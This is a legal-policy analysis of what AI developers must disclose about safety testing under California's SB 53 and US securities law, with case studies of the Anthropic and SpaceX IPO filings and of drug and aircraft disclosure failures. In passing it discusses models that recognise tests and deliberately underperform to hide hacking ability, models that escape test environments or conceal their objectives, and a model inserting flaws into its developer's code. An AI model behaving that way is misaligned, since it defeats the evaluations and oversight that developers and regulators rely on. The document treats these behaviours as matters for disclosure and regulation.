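The duty to publish probably doesn't cover fact A, the two skipped cyber tests, because the card must summarise only the assessments that the developer carried out. But if the developer's framework promised all five tests, skipping two breaches the framework, and the state could penalise that even if the card had admitted it. The sentence "Safety testing found no dangerous cyber capability" is very probably a misleading statement. The developer might reply that the sentence was about ordinary hacking, not catastrophic risk, but that would be hard to maintain if it relied on the same passage to meet its duty to summarise catastrophic risk assessments. The good-faith exception is unlikely to help a company that dropped the tests to meet a launch date, unless it had a reasonable basis for thinking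 they were redundant.

Fact B, the signs that the model recognised its tests, is a closer case. The card must summarise the results, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether that summary must mention reasons to doubt them. The Attorney General would have a stronger argument that the sentence was misleading. The outcome would then depend on the exception, which protects the developer if evaluators examined the signs and had sound reasons to trust the scores. If nobody looked into the signs, sincerity alone isn't enough, although the same claim would probably fail in a securities suit for lack of scienter.

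If the model had deliberately performed badly to hide its hacking ability, the developer might also have to report a critical safety incident, because a cyber test isn't designed to elicit deception. The state would have to show that the model was subverting the developer's "controls or monitoring" and that its conduct demonstrated materially greater catastrophic risk, so merely recognising a test wouldn't be enough.

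Omitting fact C, the biology result, doesn't make any statement in the card misleading, but it may be the easiest violation to prove. If the developer ran the test under its framework, the card had to include a summary of the result. The developer could have withheld dangerous details for public safety, but it would have had to indicate, as far as safety allowed, that it was withholding something.

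The developer's best defence is that the test was exploratory and fell outside the framework. That would be awkward to argue, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the statute lists help with biological weapons as one such risk. If a court accepted the defence, the developer could lawfully leave the result out of the card. It would have to tell the Office of Emergency Services about the result only if the test was part of an assessment of risks from using the model internally, and the summary it sent would stay confidential.

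## What counts as material in an AI safety disclosure

SB 53 bans "materially" false or misleading statements but doesn't define "materially". A California court would probably look first to securities law, which has the most detailed case law on materiality. But materiality in those cases depends on how much a fact matters to investors, while SB 53 protects the public. A test result may cost shareholders almost nothing and still reveal a risk to thousands of lives.

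### The tests for investors

In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC Industries, wanted to buy the rest. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a proxy statement, which explains a proposal before a vote. It included an investment bank's opinion that the terms were fair, but omitted the bank's view that the warrants in the deal (rights to buy National shares later) were worth about $3.50 each, although they were trading at $5.25. A shareholder sued, and an appeals court held that the omission was material because a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

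In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test as too easy to meet. Justice Thurgood Marshall required a "substantial likelihood" that the omitted fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder's vote, meaning that disclosing it would probably have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The shareholder doesn't have to prove she would have voted differently. Marshall feared that under a looser test managers would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information." He also thought judges should settle the question only when reasonable people couldn't disagree, so close cases go to trial.

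Many safety facts concern events that may never happen, and the leading case on such events is *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who had sold before the merger sued. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the total-mix test to Rule 10b-5. For uncertain events, it approved weighing an event's probability against its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". Even early merger talks may be material, because a merger can end a small company's existence.

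Basic wanted a rule that merger talks weren't material until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. One argument for the rule was that tentative news would mislead investors, and the justices replied that this assumed investors were "nitwits". A developer that hid preliminary test results because readers might misunderstand them could expect the same answer. But the justices also refused to treat a fact as material just because the company had lied about it, so a false statement about a trivial test isn't securities fraud.

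The U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) dealt with weak evidence of harm. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that investors said accounted for about 70% of its sales. From 1999, doctors told the company about patients who had lost their sense of smell after using it, and by September 2003 one doctor had seen ten such patients. Matrixx then forecast revenue growth of 50%, and later 80%. When a news agency reported that the FDA was looking into complaints, the share price fell about 12%, from $13.55 to $11.97.

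The justices unanimously rejected Matrixx's argument that the reports couldn't be material without a statistically significant number of cases. Sotomayor reasoned that consumers would probably think the risk of losing their sense of smell far outweighed relief from a cold, and that this threatened the company's main product (The Christian Science Monitor, *Supreme Court*). According to the official summary in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2011), Matrixx had called the ingredient's safety well established without running any studies to disprove the link. This resembles fact A, where a developer vouches for its testing after skipping some of the tests.

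Drug companies had feared that they would have to publish every complaint. According to HBW Insight (2011), Sotomayor answered that the total-mix test still applied, and she accepted in the opinion that many such reports won't matter to investors. Matrixx withdrew its nasal products in 2009 after an FDA warning, five years after the shareholders sued. Jurors are not supposed to use that kind of hindsight, because under the Ninth Circuit's model instruction they judge materiality by the circumstances at the time of the statement or omission.

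Accountants had long used a rule of thumb that an error below 5% of a figure is immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) permits companies to start with this rule but not to rely on it alone. A small error can matter if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, affects compliance with regulations or conceals an unlawful transaction. An intentional misstatement is also evidence of materiality, since the managers presumably thought investors would care. Companies must assess errors both individually and together.

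The bulletin gives the staff's views on financial statements and is not meant as definitive guidance for other contexts (Federal Register, 1999). Still, its reasoning applies well to safety disclosures. A shareholder might consider each of the three gaps in the system card minor, but together they suggest that the company launches products before it understands them.

### One test result, two answers

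Suppose, for illustration, that the biology result, fact C, raises the yearly chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, an increase of 9 in 100,000. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely.

If the company would lose at most $10 billion, its expected loss rises by 0.00009 × $10 billion, or $900,000 a year. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under an hour. If 100,000 people would die, expected deaths rise by 0.00009 × 100,000, or 9 a year. The fact is therefore immaterial to an investor even though it is grave for the public.

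A larger company doesn't change the result much. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so even a catastrophe that destroyed the developer would add an expected loss of only 0.009% of its value a year. With losses capped at $10 billion, the yearly chance of catastrophe would have to rise by a full percentage point for the expected loss to reach $100 million, or 5% of a $2 billion profit. That rise would add 1,000 expected deaths a year.

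An investor's lawyer could fairly object that *Basic* requires weighing probability and magnitude, not multiplying them. Investors may also fear ruin more than its expected cost suggests. And the result could cost money long before any catastrophe, if hospitals cancelled their contracts or officials delayed the launch. *Matrixx* supports that argument, since the smell reports mattered to investors because of how customers would react to them. But a danger would remain immaterial if nobody could punish the developer for it, however many people it threatened.

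The nine deaths, spread over about eight billion people, also raise each person's chance of dying by roughly 1 in 900 million a year, which someone deciding whether to use a chatbot could sensibly ignore. Only an authority responsible for the whole population has a reason to add these small risks together.

### Patients, regulators and the public

A patient wants to know what could happen to her. The ordinary tort test, which Marshall mentions in *TSC*, is whether a reasonable person would attach importance to the fact in choosing what to do. A small chance of losing her sense of smell easily meets that test for a Zicam user, because the drug's benefit is so modest. By the same standard, a hospital that uses the model would care about the skipped cyber tests but hardly at all about the biology result.

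The bar is much lower for a regulator, for whom a fact is material if it could change a decision, including a decision to order another test. A regulator can also combine weak signals from several companies. Marshall's worry about an avalanche of trivia applies less to a regulator with trained reviewers, though an office with three employees could still be overwhelmed.

The best reading of "materially" in SB 53 keeps the securities test but replaces the reasonable investor. A court would ask whether there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable member of the public, or an official protecting the public, would consider the fact important in judging catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of that risk supports this reading because it does not count falls in share value. A developer might reply that lawmakers who borrow a legal term usually borrow its settled meaning. But the settled part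 of the securities meaning is how important a fact must be, and courts judged importance from the shareholder's point of view because the statute protected shareholders.

EU sustainability reporting law uses "double materiality," which covers both risks to the company's finances and the company's effects on other people (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026). None of the ten reporting topics is specific to AI.

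### Facts a developer might leave out

For a large developer whose main product is the model, the answers would usually be these:

| Omitted fact | Material to an investor? | Material to a business customer? | Material to a regulator or the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped or weak tests | If the model is a flagship or the company promised the tests | If the tests bear on its own systems | Yes |
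| Signs that the model recognises tests | Rarely | If it relies on the results | If frequent or unexplained |
| Near misses | If costly, or if a filing calls them hypothetical | If they could happen on its systems | Yes |
| Known ways round safeguards | If customers or regulators are likely to react | If unfixed | If they unlock dangerous abilities |
| Departures from the framework | If they break the law | Rarely | Unless trivial |
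| Risks from internal use | If they threaten the company's own systems | Rarely | Yes |

Weak tests are harder to judge than skipped ones, because every test could have been stronger. The evaluators' own opinion is a sensible place to draw the line. If they thought a test was too easy or too short to rule out a dangerous ability, readers need to know that, because the developer is presenting the result as reassurance.

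A good safety result can mean less if the model recognized that it was being tested. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous hacking skill, and their tests would reveal the skill nine times in ten. A clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If the model recognizes the tests and hides the skill so well that they would reveal it only half the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 11%. A developer that knows 11% is closer to the truth and lets readers infer 2% has omitted something material to any regulator. If the model showed signs of recognition in only one transcript out of a thousand, the omission would be trivial.

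A near miss, such as a model escaping its test environment before staff stop it, costs the company nothing, so an investor may not care. For a regulator it may be the most informative fact, because catastrophes are too rare to learn from. A developer can object that one event has many possible explanations. The reports of ten Zicam patients also proved little by themselves, and drug companies have to report single cases because each one proves little alone.

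Everyone in the field knows that users can talk models out of their safeguards, so merely admitting this adds nothing to the total mix of information. A method of doing so is material if it works reliably, the developer hasn't fixed it, and it gets the model to help with weapons or hacking. Security is a good reason to withhold the method but not to claim that the safeguards are robust, since the developer can disclose how often they fail without describing how to defeat them.

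Departures from the framework range from a report filed two days late to a release that the company's own rules forbade. Serious departures matter to investors mainly under the bulletin's point about regulatory compliance, because a large California developer that ignores its framework violates SB 53. Investors can also learn something from such a breach about how the company's managers behave.

A developer's internal use of its own model is the one case where investors and the public have similar interests. If the model inserts flaws into the code it writes for its developer, the developer is harmed first. Customers would have little reason to ask about the flaws unless the code reached the products they use.

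### What researchers have found missing

Researchers have studied omissions in company filings and safety frameworks more closely than omissions in system cards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) concludes that most system cards describe the underlying model but leave out the surrounding components and their controls, such as access rules, security patches and logging. A hospital would need that information. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study that compared model cards, which are shorter documents of the same kind, with recorded incidents. It found that developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation.

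*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' frameworks against criteria for managing risk, and the median score was 18%. A framework that matched the best score any developer achieved on each criterion would still score only 54%. Some commitments also became weaker over time without clear justification. A developer that commits to little in its framework has few departures from it to disclose. None of this work measures how often a card omits a test the developer ran, which is hard for outsiders to do because they don't see the omitted results.

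The evidence on securities filings is much stronger. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems caused harm and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in them. They used language models to sort both by type of risk, and people checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a filing from before with one from after.

In half of those cases, the company never disclosed the type of risk. Filings disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but behind only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The share of incidents whose type of risk was not disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but it stayed close to 100% for harms to society.

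Company size seems to affect disclosure as the worked example predicts. Tesla, whose business depends heavily on driver assistance, had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 93% of its incidents. Amazon had done so in 8 of 150 and Apple in 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident is rarely material to companies as large as Amazon and Apple. They can't tell whether the undisclosed risks were financially unimportant or the companies omitted risks that mattered to investors, and they don't claim that any filing broke the law. Their measure is also generous, because it counts one vague sentence about the right type of risk as disclosure.

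*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that over 43% of companies mentioned AI risks in their annual reports, about seven times the share two years earlier, but often in hypothetical or boilerplate language. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that most of the world's largest companies don't publicly acknowledge any AI risks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that says little about its AI risks is managing them.

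Share prices are one measure of what investors care about. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) found that 120 failures of AI services at listed companies reduced the companies' market value. Jiang and colleagues, as cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that prices reacted less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. The share price may have already reflected the disclosed risk, in which case omitting it would have been material. Companies that disclose risks may also differ from others in ways that explain the smaller reaction. Both studies cover failures that became public, so neither measures how an unpublished test result would affect a share price. The SEC's staff called market reaction by itself "too blunt an instrument" for deciding materiality, and it is an even less precise measure of harm to people who own no shares.

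### Borrowing the cybersecurity rule

Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to report a material cyberattack on Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must also describe each year how they manage cyber risk. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI.

Under their plan, the SEC would first publish guidance with examples of material AI incidents, such as systemic model failures, major outages and significant changes to safety guardrails. It would then add an AI item to Form 8-K and a standing AI section to the annual report. They also want tougher enforcement and tighter rules on how much money a company can raise while staying private.

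They base the case partly on 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. A language model classified two thirds of the filings as positive in tone, and safety rarely came up. They argue that the cyber rule has made reports faster and easier to compare. They prefer a test of business effects because courts, boards and investors already understand it, and they consider technical thresholds for AI arbitrary.

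The most basic objection to the plan is that a company would report an event only if it had a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance or financial results. The $900,000 rise in expected loss wouldn't qualify, and neither would most skipped tests or near misses. Strauss and colleagues do suggest that companies monitor how often users get round safeguards, which could catch some problems early. But they explicitly set aside "abstract capabilities", and a worrying biology result is evidence of such a capability.

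Strauss and colleagues model their first step on the SEC's 2011 cyber guidance, but the history of cyber disclosure is also less encouraging than they suggest. Research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that, before the guidance, companies that warned of cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. The link weakened afterwards because companies began to include the warnings regardless of their exposure. However, the D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, reports that cyber disclosures grew broader and more specific over time. Both could be true if early boilerplate gave way to detail once the SEC required companies to report actual incidents.

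Another problem is that a model's tendency to recognise tests, unlike a cyberattack, has no obvious date from which to count four days. The plan also wouldn't cover private developers, which included OpenAI and Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues wrote, unless Congress or the SEC changed the rules on staying private. The SEC has so far declined to write AI-specific disclosure rules.

### What would settle the question

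Guidance would be the quickest step. California's Attorney General could publish examples of omissions the office considers material under SB 53, and New York's new AI office could write rules. Guidance wouldn't bind a court, but a developer that ignored a published example would find it harder to argue that it had acted reasonably. The 2011 cyber guidance shows the danger of listing subjects without requiring specifics, so useful examples would include numbers, such as how often a model must recognize that it is being tested before its card should mention this.

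A court ruling could settle whether materiality under SB 53 depends on the judgement of investors or the public. It would do less to settle which particular facts are material. The justices in *Basic* thought that treating any single fact as always decisive would make the test too broad or too narrow. Even after a ruling on one developer's skipped tests, another developer could argue that the tests it skipped were different.

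Agreed reporting categories would help most, because the company that benefits from silence would no longer decide what to report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests in their model reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for presenting published test results, warns of "safetywashing", where developers present complete paperwork as proof of good testing. Even so, a form can expose a gap that prose would conceal. If every card had to list the tests planned, the tests completed and the reason for any difference, a developer with five planned cyber tests and three results would have to disclose fact A before anyone argued about whether it was material.

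## Whether investor protection law can police AI safety claims

A safety omission can be material and still fall outside securities law, because private plaintiffs must also show that they traded the shares, that the omission was linked to that trade, and that they suffered a loss. Shah, Riper and Nasta, in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, call shareholder suits over self-driving cars "effectively AI product liability repackaged as securities fraud". Those suits must still meet all of these conditions.

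### A trade, a link to it and a loss

Only people who bought or sold a security can bring a private suit under Rule 10b-5. The Supreme Court adopted this limit in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975). To settle an antitrust case, a trading stamp company called Blue Chip had to offer cheap shares to retailers that had used its stamps. One retailer didn't buy, and later claimed that the prospectus had exaggerated the company's problems so that Blue Chip could sell the leftover shares to the public for more. The Court rejected the suit because the retailer had never bought any shares. Likewise, a shareholder who kept her shares because a system card reassured her has no claim under Rule 10b-5.

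The required link to a securities trade is easier to show. After the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur played down a rich ore discovery in a press release, a federal appeals court held in 1968 that a company's statement has this link if it is made in a way that would reasonably influence investors, even if the company isn't trading its own shares. A listed developer's system card would very likely qualify, since analysts read it. A confidential summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services probably wouldn't, because investors never see it.

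But investors can sue only over misleading statements about a company whose shares they bought. Frutarom, an Israeli flavourings maker, allegedly concealed bribes before an American company bought it. The buyer's shareholders sued Frutarom, and the federal appeals court in New York ruled against them in 2022 because they had never owned Frutarom shares. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in 2024. Someone who bought Amazon shares because Amazon had invested in Anthropic therefore couldn't sue Anthropic over its system cards.

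Proving a loss is often the hardest part of an investor's claim. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), investors said a company had misled them about the prospects of an asthma device. The Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price isn't a loss in itself, because a buyer who resells before the truth comes out loses nothing. If a developer's skipped safety tests stay secret and nothing goes wrong, its investors have no claim, however dangerous the model is. The SEC could still act, but it would have to show that the deception was connected to the purchase or sale of securities.

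### The same system card under three kinds of owner

Suppose it emerges that a developer skipped two cyber tests, and the cancelled contracts and investigations that follow destroy $20 billion of its value.

If news about a listed developer's safety tests reduces its value from $400 billion to $380 billion, its shares fall 5%, and an expert witness can probably tie the fall to the news. If the developer is instead a division of a listed company worth $4 trillion, as Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, the same $20 billion loss lowers the parent's shares by only 0.5%. Large companies' shares often move more than that in a day for no clear reason, so shareholders will struggle to prove that the news caused their loss. They will also struggle to show that the tests were material to a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

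A private developer is subject to Rule 10b-5 whenever it sells shares, but few people can use the rule against it. Its shares have no public market price, so each buyer must prove that she personally relied on the claim. A venture fund can negotiate for access to test records and written promises about them, which protects the fund but doesn't inform the public. These sales can be enormous. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

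### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement (S-1) on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Risk factors took up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). They were 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

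Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It said its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives.

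Much of the risk disclosure in Anthropic's SEC filing is in the present or past tense, which matters after the rulings against Alphabet and Facebook over risks they described as hypothetical. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also said that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company disclosed an FTC inquiry and models that had escaped testing.

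A week after the first filing, Anthropic added a warning to investors that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI, a threshold that triggers extra safety rules (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This is a good example of what securities rules can do. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to correct its prospectus quickly, since Section 11 makes it liable even for honest mistakes.

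Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and worries about its risks, was less impressed. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company, so it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger. Some of that is a matter of taste. But he doesn't discuss the legal effect of 94 pages of general warnings, which inform readers about categories of danger but also make it harder to sue over any particular test. If Anthropic had left out a worrying biology result like fact C, a buyer who sued would have to explain why the result mattered when the company had already told her that its models could help weapon makers.

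### What SpaceX left out

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026 and went public on 12 June, raising $75 billion. The risk factors in SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) run from page 26 to page 64 and cover its rocket and satellite businesses as well as AI.

Critics complained that SpaceX had told investors little about the risk that Grok could help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape control. The complaint appears to come from a May letter to SpaceX investors by four advocacy groups: Guidelight AI Standards, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Encode AI and The Midas Project. According to WIRED, the groups argued that xAI lagged behind the industry in publishing detailed plans for limiting risk. They also wanted SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep building frontier models,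 since SpaceX had agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic.

SpaceX did disclose allegations that people had used its AI products to create sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, as Satter, Wang and Dastin report for Reuters. It added that it had already lost access to some markets. An investor could argue that listing these images among misuse risks, but not weapons, implies that weapons aren't a concern. That argument resembles the one Moab lost, so it would probably fail under Rule 10b-5. Under Section 11, she could argue that the SEC's general disclosure items required SpaceX to discuss the weapons risk, but she would have to show that the risk was material to SpaceX as a whole, which is difficult when it arises in one division of a large company.

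Other complaints concerned money more than safety. Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the offering over what she called "troubling gaps" in the company's books. Four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, complained to the SEC that SpaceX hadn't mentioned that most of xAI's co-founders had left. It thought SpaceX should have considered whether xAI had lost value. The SEC declined to comment, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SOC can't sue because it owns no SpaceX shares.

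Even SpaceX's shareholders may find it hard to sue. The company's bylaws require claims under the federal securities laws to go to a Texas business court or, failing that, to arbitration, and they ban class actions. Few small investors would pay for a fraud case on their own. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect a court challenge to the arrangement, which is new and untested.

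SpaceX also let insiders start selling some of their shares within two or three months of the offering, rather than the more usual six. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) explains that once insiders' unregistered shares mix with the registered ones, later buyers usually can't tell which kind they own, and they lose their Section 11 claim. Section 11 covers only shares that buyers can trace to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about Slack.

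### Few investor suits concern safety

No investor appears to have sued Anthropic or SpaceX over safety disclosures as of early December 2026. The closest case is an employment suit by a former xAI engineer, who claims the company fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

Investors have sued many other companies over AI. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy, counted seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* (2026). Shah and colleagues, at another consultancy, also found 16 in 2025, about 8% of all securities class actions that year, and 51 since 2020. They sorted the 51 by allegation, counting some suits more than once.

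| Allegation | Suits, 2020–2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company exaggerated its AI | 33 | Apple promoted AI features for which it allegedly had no working prototype |
| It hid risks or limits of its AI | 18 | The Trade Desk allegedly described problems with its advertising platform as hypothetical after they had begun |
| Its AI failed | 6 | Upstart's lending model allegedly misjudged rising interest rates |

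Neither count has a category for safety. Of the suits that Shah and colleagues describe, three concern products whose failure could injure people: Tesla's self-driving system, General Motors' Cruise cars and a weapons scanner made by Evolv that allegedly missed some weapons. There may be a few more among the 51, but most of the suits are about revenue and product performance. None of the suits they describe concerns a test for catastrophic risk.

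The results so far are modest. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of nine rulings between 2023 and mid-2025, and in each the judge dismissed at least some claims. Eight suits had settled by January 2026, for a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally, though eight settlements are too few to prove much. Plaintiffs' lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government say that courts dismiss AI suits less often than others. Both could be right, because a judge can dismiss some claims and let the rest of the suit proceed.

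### The case for relying on the SEC

The United States has no federal AI regulator, but it does have the SEC, whose staff review a company's registration statement before the company can sell shares to the public and can ask it questions. The rules cover statements in any format, and companies take them seriously because the sums are large. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and it ended up selling more at a higher price. Section 11 caps buyers' recovery at the offering price, so the theoretical maximum is above $57 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

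Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), who helped write the plan for an AI item on Form 8-K, argue more broadly in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that the main risks of AI come from companies chasing profit and market share, which investor disclosure has long dealt with. They deliberately leave out runaway superintelligence because they don't think it belongs in corporate filings, though Anthropic's lawyers evidently disagreed a year later.

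In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance under which companies would define what they mean by AI, describe any board oversight of it and report its material effects on their operations and consumers. Atkins, the SEC's chairman, answered that existing rules based on materiality could handle AI, and cautioned against detailed requirements for each new technology. The SEC hasn't adopted the recommendation. Even if it did, developers wouldn't have to disclose skipped tests unless they were material to investors, so the guidance would be of limited use to safety researchers.

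### Harms that other people bear

The main objection, made by Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, is that Anthropic listed catastrophe, job losses and rogue AI agents as things that might cost it money, without estimating the harm its products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti, a business school dean, compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he had assembled with Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once in passing and didn't mention people losing their skills. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering harms to other people.

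Harms to others become costs to the company once victims sue, regulators impose penalties or customers leave, so securities disclosure improves as other laws get stronger. If courts held developers liable for cyberattacks that their models made possible, the skipped cyber tests would matter far more to shareholders. But Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear any losses beyond what the company and its insurers could pay, and the share price would not reflect those losses.

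Investors may also want AI developers to be less cautious. Straight Arrow News points out in *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* that shareholders could punish a developer that held back if a rival releases a stronger model first. When investors win a class action, the company usually pays, so current shareholders compensate earlier ones and people harmed by the model get nothing from the suit.

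The SEC also does not check whether a developer's safety claims are true. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The same page describes Anthropic's duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and at a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

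### What would settle it

Researchers can now measure some of the facts in dispute. Until 2026, few frontier developers had shares of their own that would react to news about safety. Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can check whether its share price falls when a safety failure comes to light, and compare its reaction with Alphabet's after similar news about Google DeepMind. If prices barely move, investors will rarely be able to prove a loss, and private suits won't police safety claims, however courts view system cards. If prices fall sharply, somebody will sue, and a judge will have to decide whether a system card written for users misled shareholders. The challenge to SpaceX's bylaws matters almost as much, because other developers could copy the bylaws if courts uphold them.

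No share price or ruling of that kind would resolve Chakravorti's objection, because a court can't extend a shareholder's claim to people who own no shares. A legislature would have to require developers to disclose dangers to everyone else, as California's has begun to do.

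## How misleading safety omissions were punished in other industries

A law that makes developers disclose dangers to everyone will change little unless somebody enforces it. Frontier AI laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. Drug makers, aircraft manufacturers and operators of driverless cars have had to report safety information to US agencies for longer, and agencies have caught some of them leaving some of it out.

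### Avandia and the missing annual report data

GlaxoSmithKline's (GSK) diabetes drug Avandia had worldwide sales of nearly $3.4 billion in 2006. Between 2001 and 2007, GSK left some safety data on the drug out of its required annual reports to the FDA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012). Some of the missing data came from two studies that GSK had begun because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart.

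A 2004 court settlement in New York required GSK to post its trial results on a public website (Medical Xpress, 2010). Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, combined 42 trials, 35 of them from that website. GSK had never otherwise published 26 of those 35, MDedge reported. Nissen's paper appeared in May 2007 and linked GSK's drug Avandia to a 43% higher risk of heart attack.

A scientist reviewing the paper for the journal had already faxed it to GSK. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), a GSK statistician found no statistical reason to disregard the result. The head of research told colleagues by email that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all reached comparable conclusions about the risk of ischemic events, in which the heart gets too little blood. GSK then attacked the paper in public. The staff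 also found that after a diabetes specialist, John Buse, raised concerns about heart problems in 1999, GSK complained to his university and threatened to sue him. In *GlaxoSmithKline responds to US Senate Committee on Finance report on Avandia*, the company denied concealing safety information and called the staff's account unbalanced.

In July 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to failing to report the Avandia data and paid a criminal fine of $242.6 million, about 7% of one year's sales of the drug. All three offences in the plea were misdemeanours, according to Rx Compliance Report's *GSK's $3 Billion Settlement Reflects Continued Expansion In Scope Of Pharma Plea* (2012). GSK paid another $657 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act that it had misled doctors about Avandia's safety, for instance by promoting a good cholesterol profile without well-controlled studies to support it. The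 Act lets the government recover money it paid out because of fraud, in this case through public health programmes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* lists four whistleblower suits in the wider settlement, but they concerned the promotion of drugs for unapproved uses, not the missing Avandia data.

Prosecutors acknowledged that GSK had given the FDA the data "in other forms". The crime was leaving it out of the report that FDA reviewers use to spot safety trends, so prosecutors didn't have to show that anyone at the FDA was deceived. Nor did they have to show that Avandia caused heart attacks, which proved to be a harder question than it looked in 2007. That July, FDA scientists associated the drug with about 83,000 excess heart attacks. The agency restricted it in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in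 2013 after a new review of a large GSK trial found no higher risk of heart attack than with standard diabetes drugs. Senate staff had reported, however, that GSK knew by 2004 that this trial was too small to answer questions about heart safety. An AI developer with a comparable duty to report would likewise break the rule by holding back an ambiguous biology result, even if the result proved to be a false alarm.

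### Boeing and the group that didn't know

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the plane's nose up in certain high-speed turns. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose back down. One group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided whether the plane was airworthy, and another decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing wanted the second group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours, because simulator training would have cost airlines much more and made the plane harder to sell.

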